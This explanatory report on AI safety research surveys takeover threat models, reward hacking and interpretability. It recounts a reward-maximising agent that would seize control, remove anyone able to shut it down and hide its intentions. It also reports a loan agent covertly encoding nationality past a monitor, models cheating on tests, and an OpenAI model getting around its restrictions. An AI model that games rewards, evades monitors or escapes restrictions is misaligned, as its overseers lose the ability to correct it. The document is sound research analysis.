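*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposed that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". In an October 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, defined such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The main example is a system trained by reinforcement learning to maximize reward over a long period.

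Suppose people reward such an agent for good work and withhold the reward for bad work. The agent could earn its reward by working well, or it could seize control of whatever delivers the reward and set it to the maximum. Seizing control pays more as long as nobody switches the agent off afterwards, so the agent would also have a reason to get rid of anyone who could. In the interview, Cohen made this conclusion depend on five conditions:

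- The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
- It gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
- It does not rule out in advance that interfering with its reward signal would bring high reward.
- Experimenting with that signal is not extremely costly.
- There are actions the agent could take that would lead to a successful takeover.

Cohen thinks that if all five hold, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take over human infrastructure, with human extinction a likely side effect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the agent would have to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan, since people would shut it down if they found out.

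This makes the danger hard to test for. To learn whether an agent would escape, testers have to give it an opportunity, and if the opportunity is real, the agent might escape. They could stage a false opportunity, but an agent that recognised the test would behave well to pass. Cohen expects that staged tests could work for years on the best agents available and then fail on the first one that recognises them. Cohen and colleagues therefore want strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents, as well as the ban. Cohen would relax the rules once someone can show how to build such agents safely.

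Rohin Shah, who heads work on the alignment and safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, doubts that training would produce such an agent by default. Speaking only for himself in an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he agreed that developers could easily, by accident, train a model to deceive them. But he expects them to run reinforcement learning over "a week or a month at most". A model trained this way should learn to get a high score by the end of that period, cheating if it can. Taking over the world only makes sense for a much longer-term goal. Shah concedes that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and says he knows of no argument that rules this out.

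Cohen's and Shah's arguments could both be right, because Cohen's is about what an agent would do if it maximised long-term reward, while Shah's is about whether training creates such an agent. There is little direct evidence on the main question, which is what happens to a goal learned in short training tasks when the model later runs for much longer. The Sokoban agent learned a preference among routes that wasn't in its reward, so we can't infer a system's goals from its reward alone. But a learned goal could just as easily be more short-sighted than the reward as less.

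Shah's argument also depends on the length of training tasks, which developers control. Companies have a commercial reason to train on longer tasks, and each increase in length weakens the argument a little. A regulator who finds the argument convincing should therefore ask developers how long their training tasks are.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measure of how long a task models can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs a model on the same tasks. A fitted curve relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. We can write such a curve as

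P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person takes, b sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and H is the 50% time horizon. If H is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour and 80% of those that take 15 minutes. Its 80% time horizon is then 15 minutes. These are lengths of human work, and the model itself may need much more or much less time.

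In *Time Horizon 1.1*, an update from January 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR has since measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

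The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while the UK AI Security Institute later estimated a little over four months for the horizon at an 80% success rate. Growth has clearly sped up, but the exact rate depends on the period and the success rate used.

Cheating has made the newest figures harder to interpret. In June 2026 METR published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ in how they score runs where the model cheated. METR did not consider them robust. No way of scoring these runs is obviously correct, because a model that passes by exploiting a flaw in the test has shown some ability, but not the one the task was meant to measure.

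A developer can use time horizons to judge how much work a model might complete between human checks. Time horizons don't show whether the model has any long-term goal or why it succeeds on longer tasks, which could be because it plans better or just makes fewer mistakes.

### Reliable steps and long tasks

A model can complete much longer tasks without planning any better. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing t steps is p^t, and setting this equal to one half gives the number of steps it can complete half the time:

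H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the horizon is about 693. When p is close to 1, the formula is roughly H = 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. On a test of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score by less than one percentage point.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. It then tests execution alone by giving models a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

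All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model tested, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge and the smaller models could already do a single step.

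Accuracy fell as the task went on, so the formula's assumption of a constant error rate was wrong. To find out why, the team edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. At turn 100, models did worse the more errors the record contained. The largest models, with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect when the record was correct but also got worse when it was full of mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text with many mistakes is likely to contain more.

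Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because the training rewards correct answers over likely continuations, or because the models' earlier reasoning was no longer in the record. Removing old turns from the record also helped models that don't reason first. Developers could try this on long tasks, though many require the model to remember what it has done.

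Models could do many more steps in one turn when they reasoned in writing. Even large models could not reliably add more than six numbers without written reasoning, but GPT-5 managed 2,176 with it at an accuracy of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

The formula also leaves out recovery from mistakes. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them. Only 0.1% of steps then ruin the task, and the horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. Programmers catch errors this way by running tests after each change, and AI agents can do the same. The formula also doesn't account for steps of very different difficulty or for mistakes that do no harm.

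The formula also doesn't cover how a model decides which steps to take. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) attributes failures on long tasks to how models make this decision. It argues that reasoning step by step is not planning, and reports that adding an explicit planning mechanism improved results across several tasks and models. This is consistent with the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, which showed that poor execution is enough to make a model fail. Because that experiment gave models the plan in advance, it couldn't measure how often poor planning causes failures in ordinary work.

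Developers and regulators should therefore test models directly on long tasks, because how long a model can work can change tenfold without showing up in its results on short tasks. They also shouldn't treat a longer time horizon as evidence of more far-sighted planning. Sinha and colleagues found the main effects in models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, so this insight didn't require a frontier model.

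### Training without rewards for distant outcomes

If the danger comes from training agents on long-term reward, developers could try training them without it. Cohen had earlier proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and is trained only on the reward it gets before the door opens. The agent would have no incentive to affect the world outside, but it would be awkward to use in a business.

*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a less restrictive method aimed at reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, one action sets up a later one, and neither would earn the reward alone.

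In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's action at step i to increase

r_i + γ × r_(i+1) + γ² × r_(i+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The algorithm strengthens any action that tends to lead to high reward later, even if nobody understands why it works. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the sum with

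r_i + a_i

where a_i is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer has to give this estimate without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still learn to take steps towards a distant goal, but only steps that look sensible to the overseer.

In one experiment, an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The team built the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time.

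With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored higher than it could have without using the applicant's nationality, although the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the team changed only the nationality on the applications, the agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent got roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

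The experiment shows that a reward for the final decision can teach an agent to send itself information that a monitor misses. It doesn't show that the monitor taught the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that the agent gained by mentioning nationality, and it still used hidden signals. Farquhar and colleagues think the underlying model was already reluctant to mention nationality.

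MONA works only if approval doesn't depend on outcomes, because an overseer who rates actions by their results restores the incentive that MONA was meant to remove. When the team based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary, the agent again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality.

In the loan experiment, the MONA agent earned up to 30 percentage points less reward, the gap between what cash flow and nationality could predict. Nobody wanted the decisions that earned those extra points, so the agent did worse only by the flawed measure. In a second experiment, an agent wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, the agent wrote tests that were too easy and programs that passed them. The MONA agent earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on good tests it had never seen.

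MONA can make it harder for an agent to learn good strategies that people don't understand. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had trouble learning it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where they think developers can still find and correct most reward hacking.

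Developers could compromise by counting rewards a few steps ahead. The team tried this in a small grid game where an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could score twice. The fully short-sighted agent didn't learn this trick, but agents trained with a long enough horizon did. But when approval was inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. A developer has to find a horizon long enough for the agent to complete the task but too short for it to learn the trick, which is much harder outside a small game.

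MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as flattering a user, and it can't remove a bad goal a model picked up elsewhere in training. For systems it suits, though, it offers a way to avoid some of the incentives Cohen describes without giving up long tasks altogether. The evidence for this comes from experiments with a small language model and a grid game, well below the frontier of 2025.

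### What OpenAI learned from a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems that the company found only after it began using a long-horizon model internally. The general-purpose model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. While working on assigned tasks, it sometimes got around its restrictions. OpenAI's existing safety evaluations had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

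OpenAI attributes the problem largely to persistence. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying. The safeguards had also checked actions one at a time, although a series of acceptable actions can lead to a result nobody would approve. The model also got worse at remembering its instructions during long runs.

OpenAI responded by building new evaluations from the failures it had seen and training the model to remember instructions for longer, which it says also kept the model aligned for longer. It added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. When OpenAI repeated a small set of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access.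 OpenAI gave no detection rates and was assessing its own system, so outsiders can't tell how well the monitor works.

The loan experiment suggests that OpenAI should be careful about using the monitor's verdicts as a reward in training, because the model might learn to misbehave in ways the monitor can't see. Pausing a session doesn't create that incentive unless the pauses affect the model's training.

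OpenAI's experience fits Shah's prediction better than Cohen's. The model broke rules to finish its assigned task, and OpenAI reports no sign that the model had a long-term goal of its own. But this is weak evidence against Cohen, whose argument concerns far more capable agents that would hide such a goal. OpenAI's experience also shows that a model can be dangerous without a long-term goal, since breaking out of restrictions to finish an ordinary task can already do harm.

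The case that these findings depended on frontier models is stronger than in any of the earlier examples, because earlier models stopped too soon for researchers to study the same persistence in them. The broader lesson, that a monitor has to look at whole sequences of actions, could have been learned sooner. Farquhar and colleagues had already shown in a much weaker model how two harmless-looking steps can combine into a forbidden one. OpenAI also concluded that evaluations should last as long as real use. At least one of its incidents occurred during an internal evaluation, which suggests that longer safety tests could have caught some of these failures before the company began using the model.

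## Language models built to be readable

The commenter under Sotala's post suggested building transparency into a model. A model has built-in transparency if its architecture or training makes part of its computation readable from the start. The teams that found plans in the Sokoban agent and in language models worked without this, trying to decode finished networks.

One argument for building readable models is that ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping its computations tidy, so analysis after training may look for a structure that isn't there. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues make this argument in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), written for Guide Labs, a company that builds readable models. They cite Korznikov and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and that random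 versions match trained ones on some tests. These findings don't discredit specific predictions that came true, such as the prediction that an edit would change both a rhyme and the words leading up to it. But researchers who confirm one feature this way can't tell how many others they have missed.

Many people assume that a readable model must perform worse. Requiring readability rules out some networks, and the best of the remaining ones can't have a lower training loss than the best overall. If the assumption is right, a company that makes its models readable falls behind competitors that don't, and a regulator who requires readability has to justify the worse performance. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed the assumption in 2019, arguing that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that a readable one is among them. But Rudin's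 examples were mostly small prediction problems, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and language models are a much harder case.

### Concept bottlenecks

In 2020 Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models, which compute their answers in two steps:

input → concepts → output

A model that identifies birds might first score a photograph for concepts such as "red wings" and "curved beak", then predict the species from those scores alone. People label the training photographs with the concepts, and the model learns to predict both the concepts and the species. If the second step is a weighted sum, anyone can see how much each concept contributed to the answer.

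A fixed list of concepts always leaves something out. In 2024 Ismail and colleagues therefore added a second channel to models that generate images or other data, to carry whatever the named concepts don't capture. This channel preserves information the model needs, but it also lets unnamed information reach the output. Guide Labs later built a language model on this design. OpenAI tried a method that needs no list of concepts.

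### Removing most of a network's connections

A weight is a parameter that sets how strongly one part of a network affects another. In an ordinary, dense network, almost every weight is nonzero, so a concept can be spread over many neurons and a neuron can take part in many concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most weights to zero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

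The team trained small models with GPT-2's design on Python code. After every update, the training program kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. It usually started by keeping all the weights, then gradually kept fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for a circuit, the smallest part of the network that can do the task by itself. Their program gave every node (a neuron or a similar unit) a switch. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation, so it can't respond to the input. The program adjusted the switches to minimise

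task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets how much a small circuit matters. The team accepted a circuit if its loss on the task was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

On average, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Each circuit could do its task with the rest of the network switched off. Performance dropped sharply when the team switched off only the circuit's nodes, so the model depended on them.

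One circuit closes a piece of quoted text in Python, which has to end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in four steps:

1. At the opening mark, a neuron near the start of the network becomes active for either kind of quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. When the text is due to end, an attention head looks back over the earlier tokens and uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
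3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the current position.
4. A positive signal makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative one makes it predict a single mark.

The team worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, and only partly understood the one that tracks a variable's data type.

The circuit for nested lists better shows how such knowledge could help with safety. In Python, a list inside another list must end with two closing brackets. The model detects every opening bracket, averages this signal over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. From this, the team predicted two ways to fool the model. Extra opening brackets in an earlier comment should make it close a simple list twice, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the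 model closes it only once. Both attacks worked, and the second also worked on dense models of similar ability. A developer could study a small readable model to find flaws that ordinary models share, although nobody has yet done this for a dangerous behaviour.

### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues found that if the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Spreading the same number of nonzero weights over a wider network made the models better at predicting text and their circuits smaller. Training on more text also improved prediction, but generally made the circuits larger.

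Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips multiply full tables of numbers quickly but gain little speed from zeros scattered through them. The team expects better software to help but doubts that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. It has not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and GPT-3 had thousands of times as many.

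The team proposes using sparse models to explain dense ones. It trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When the researchers replaced the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark with its signal for a single one, and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second edit, involving the colon at the end of a line, had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest training a sparse partner only on an important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, because explaining a whole frontier model would take too many resources.

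### Whether single weights have a meaning

A small circuit for one task doesn't show what its parts do elsewhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters across all kinds of text.

They set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and proposed up to 100 rules, for example that the weight matters after a verb of speaking. To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

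recovery = 1 − (loss that remains / loss caused by removing the weight)

They then restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should repair little of the damage. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.0002, that repairs 80% of the damage. A rule counted as good if restoring the weight where it applied repaired at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens. The last condition excludes empty rules such as "always".

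| Model | Weights with a good rule, same text | Weights whose rule held up on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights in the MLP layers. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture and differ mainly in sparsity. Sparse training made about six times as many weights understandable by the strict test. Nearly all of Pythia's rules failed on new text, which shows how easily a language model can invent a plausible explanation.

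Even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the remaining weights have no rule that passes. Among weights with a large effect on the loss, about a quarter in the sparse models have a rule that passes. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases. So although a sparse network is easier to read than a dense one, researchers still can't read most of it.

### The concept layer in Steerling-8B

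In August 2026 Guide Labs presented Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and a much larger concept bottleneck. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore tokens that have been replaced with blanks. It writes 64 tokens at a time, starting from blanks and filling in the position it is most confident about first. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because the model learns how to treat a blank, so a user can measure how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing it with one. Most ordinary language models are not trained on blanks.

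The concept layer sits between the last ordinary layer and the output. It splits the activations at that point, h, into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a sum of 33,732 named concepts, each multiplied by a score between 0 and 1. The second, u, is a similar sum of about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model develops during training. The third, ε, is the remainder. After the main part of training, the team limited the model to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per token, so a person has at most 160 to inspect for each one.

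The model turns h into a score for every token it could write, and a higher score means a higher probability. Because this last step is linear, the score of a token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the list of output weights for that token. If "Paris" had a score of 9, a user might see that 5 points came from named concepts such as European capitals, 3 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder.

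The split is exact because the remainder is defined as h − k − u, so the three parts would add up even if the concept scores were random. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact split can still be useless if the remainder carries all the information. To push information into the concepts, they blanked out 10% of the remainder at random during training, and later 30%. They also rewarded the model for scoring named concepts correctly, for capturing the rest in unnamed concepts, and for keeping the two kinds of concept from overlapping.

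### Labelling a trillion tokens

To train the named concepts, Guide Labs needed far more labeled text than people could label by hand. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had an existing language model, Mistral Small, tag each one. This produced about 14 million different tags. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates, and the language model named the remaining clusters. Guide Labs then trained a small model to label 1.5 trillion tokens with these concepts.

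The labels show which concepts occur in a passage but not where. If k_t is a concept's score at token t, the model's estimate that the concept occurs somewhere in the passage is

1 − (1 − k_1) × (1 − k_2) × …

Training compares this number with the label. Two tokens with a score of 0.5 each, for example, give an estimate of 0.75.

The company also checked whether people recognise the concepts. Nine annotators judged a sample of 100 concepts from lists of typical words alone. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent. In a blind comparison of names for 34 concepts, annotators gave the machine-written names an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for names of similar but wrong concepts. The machine-written names are therefore about as good as human ones, but a fair number of the concepts may not be clear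 ideas.

Which concepts are on the list matters more for safety. About 33,600 of them describe subject matter, and only eight belong to a group Guide Labs calls alignment-relevant. A user can therefore learn a lot about the topics behind an answer, but much less about whether it was meant to mislead.

### Whether edits to the concepts work

If a concept drives a model's output, strengthening it should make the text express more of that concept. Guide Labs tested this by adding a concept's direction to the model's activations and having an AI judge rate the text from 0 to 2 on both expression of the concept and quality. After pretraining, the edited model scored 1.07 for expression and 0.97 for quality. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt instead gave 0.91 and 1.59, a better balance. Some of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the team amplified them.

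The team concluded that the model had not learned to respond to such edits because its training had included none. They added four short training phases that edited concepts and rewarded the model for writing matching words. In the final run, the two scores rose to 1.25 and 1.06. Steering improved because the model was trained to respond to edits, so the higher scores don't show that the concepts had been driving the original model's text in the way the split suggests.

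### Guide Labs' claim of a fixed cost

Guide Labs claims that the concept layer imposes a small penalty that stays the same as models scale. To test this, it trained ordinary next-token models and diffusion models, with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of compute. It then fitted scaling laws to the results, much as Hoffmann and colleagues did for Chinchilla.

For the best models at each compute budget C, loss fell roughly as C^(−0.060) in next-token models without the concept layer and C^(−0.070) in those with it. For diffusion models, the exponents were −0.053 without the layer and −0.072 with it. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper curves to the smallest models being handicapped by the concept layer, which makes up about 89% of their parameters. The layer makes up about 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B and would make up under 1% in a frontier model. Taken literally,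 the exponents mean that the loss of models with the layer falls 2% to 4% relative to that of the others with every tenfold increase in compute. Models with the layer would then eventually overtake the others, though Madsen and colleagues don't claim this.

The sweeps therefore give good reason to think that the performance penalty doesn't grow within the range tested, but they don't show how large it is at 8 billion parameters. The best forecast from the small models was a loss of 2.61, but Steerling-8B reached 2.72. The fit is also loose, with a 90% interval of 0.14 to 2.47 for the loss that would remain with unlimited resources.

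Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size whose developers had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Before instruction fine-tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven tests, about 11% lower than the 57.8% average of six other models. It did better than two of them, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B. The gap was wider after instruction fine-tuning. Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six tests, 26% lower than the 45.4% average of five other models.

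This comparison can't show how much readability lowers performance, since the models also differ in compute, training data and design. Some of Steerling-8B's weakness came from mistakes unrelated to its use of concepts. Guide Labs had hidden too many tokens late in pretraining, which lowered some scores, and had used too little mathematics and code. A better test would compare Steerling-8B with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data with the same compute.

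One of the company's smaller experiments is more direct evidence that making a model readable can reduce its performance. Making the model partly readable reduced performance only a little, but when the company removed the remainder, so that all information had to pass through named or unnamed concepts, performance fell so much that the company put the remainder back.

### Leakage

Critics of concept bottlenecks object that a model can use information that the concepts' names don't describe. In Steerling-8B, such information could pass through the unnamed concepts, the remainder, or even a named concept. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The model would report the concept's contribution correctly, but a user could not learn from the name everything the concept conveys. Similarly, the loan agent in the MONA experiment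 passed on nationality through the tone of a summary that seemed innocent.

Guide Labs measured how the concept layer changed over the three stages of training:

| Measure | Pretraining | Further training on better data | Instruction fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scores from named and unnamed concepts | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
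| Match between a concept's name and the words it promotes (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The company reads the first row as evidence that predictions depend mostly on concepts. But this share includes unnamed concepts, so it would be just as high if the named ones contributed nothing. It also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative. If named concepts added 50 points to a score, unnamed ones subtracted 50 and the remainder added 10, the share would be 91%, even though the concepts' contributions canceled out and the final score came from the remainder. A separate figure for the named concepts would be much more useful.

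Madsen and colleagues address leakage through unnamed concepts mainly by penalizing overlap, which pushes those concepts to carry different information from the named ones. In the instruction-tuned model, the version most people would use, the overlap was 85% higher than at the previous stage. They suggest that concepts behave differently in conversations but have not established the cause. The penalty also detects only linear relations. If one number is always the square of another that varies evenly between −1 and 1, the two are uncorrelated even though the second completely determines the first. Madsen and colleagues reply that the split requires only linear independence, because the output step is linear. Linear independence keeps the contributions from being counted twice, but it doesn't guarantee that a name describes everything its concept carries.

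The larger problem is that, even with a perfect penalty, a dangerous consideration that nobody listed would go into the unnamed channel, which is designed to carry whatever the list omits. A user could see that unnamed concepts mattered but would still have to analyze the model after training to work out what they meant.

To keep named concepts from carrying hidden information, the researchers trained the concepts' scores to match the labels. For part of training, they also replaced the model's own scores with the correct ones, so that extra information in its scores could not help it predict text. They phased out these replacements in the later stages because the model had to work for users, who have no correct scores to supply, but this removed a protection against leakage. Each label applies to a whole passage, so the model can also leak information by varying a concept's score from token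 to token while still matching the label.

Leakage takes a different form in OpenAI's sparse models, where researchers name the parts only after finding a circuit. The pruning test checks one route by holding the nodes outside the circuit at their averages, which removes any information they would carry to the output. But the names can still be incomplete. The four main parts of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network and use only nine of them for this task. Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes mean the same thing throughout the training text and others don't. They concede that concepts are still partly spread across nodes, and that holding nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. They think wider networks might separate the concepts further.

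Guide Labs itself made all the measurements of Steerling-8B, including those of leakage. An outside tester could probe the named concepts' scores for unrelated information, such as a person's gender, then change those scores to see whether the model uses that information.

### Why the two teams disagree about cost

OpenAI's team concludes that making a model readable greatly reduces its efficiency, while Guide Labs concludes that it has little effect. Both can be right, because they made different things readable. OpenAI constrained every weight in the network so that a person can follow a computation from input to output. Guide Labs left the network almost unchanged and added a layer at the end, and it says it doesn't claim to make the whole model understandable. About 96% of Steerling-8B's parameters lie outside this concept layer. A user can learn that a concept contributed to a word,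 but not how the network arrived at that concept.

The computing time these models need also depends on hardware. Current chips lose most of their speed when zeros are scattered through a model's weights, while a concept layer uses the same kind of arithmetic as the rest of the model. Better software could therefore make OpenAI's method faster without making the models less readable.

So there is no single answer to whether making a model readable worsens its performance. Even if a good readable model exists, as Rudin argues it may, developers may not be able to find it affordably. A regulator requiring "interpretable" models would have to specify what people must be able to read, since a developer could satisfy a loose rule with a layer that shows only the topics of an answer.

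Neither models with a concept layer nor sparse models would yet let an inspector catch a capable system planning something harmful. A concept layer at the end of a network explains the choice of the next word but may not show a plan for a later one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan to end a line with "rabbit", for example, appeared in features inside the network before the model wrote the line. A sparse network could in principle show every step of such a plan, but today's sparse models are far too weak to plan anything dangerous.

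Developers can already use this work to look for shared flaws in small sparse models, as with the bracket attack, or to record which topics contributed to a model's answers and investigate unexpected ones. Neither use required a frontier model. OpenAI's models were tiny, and Steerling-8B took about an eighth of the compute that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla four years earlier. The results are still capability-assisted, because Guide Labs relied on existing language models to tag its 44 million passages and on scaling laws to plan its training.

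## Written reasoning as a view of the model's thinking

OpenAI and Guide Labs deliberately made language models more readable, through sparse models and a concept layer respectively. Developers trying to raise test scores also made models more transparent as a by-product, because leading models now usually write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, gives people a partial view of how a model reaches its answer, and safety teams have come to depend on it.

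In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solved more maths problems when the prompt included a few worked solutions, because the models then wrote out their own steps. Companies later used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write out steps without needing worked solutions in the prompt. In the simplest version, the model writes reasoning of any length and receives a reward if its final answer is correct.

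Some safety researchers had wanted visible reasoning for its own sake. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation, started the Visible Thoughts Project, which offered to pay writers for long interactive stories annotated with the narrator's thoughts. A model trained on such stories might learn to show its own thoughts. A commenter under Sotala's 2022 post had the similar idea of training a model on text with the reasoning written out, noted that MIRI had long been interested in this, and guessed that Google might take it up. Visible reasoning later became standard because companies wanted better answers.

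### Why hard problems end up in the text

Almost all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Later layers can use the results of earlier ones, but not the other way round. To get a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write it down as a token, which then enters the network at the first layer.

Suppose a model has to start with 7 and, ten times, double the number and subtract 3. It has four layers, each of which can do one step, so by the top layer it has reached 11, 19, 35 and 67, with six steps left. If it writes down 67, it can get to 1,027 with the next token, and two more steps give the answer, 4,099. Anyone who reads "67, 1027, 4099" can check the calculation. A researcher can also test whether the model relies on the text by changing 67 to 68, which should change the answer to 4,163.

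Real layers don't divide up the work this neatly, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about real transformers. The paper, a joint statement by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, argues that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point. It adds that models often reason in writing even when they don't need to, though further training could change this tendency.

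The argument applies only to tasks that a model can't solve without writing. In the example, a ten-layer model could reach 4,099 without writing anything, and so could a smaller one that knew the shortcut 3 + 4 × 2^10. As models improve, fewer tasks require them to write. Korbak and colleagues also concede that a model could write down only the harmless part of its reasoning, or use words in a sense that people can't decode. They think such undecodable language is unlikely for now, because pretraining on human text teaches models to use words much as people do.

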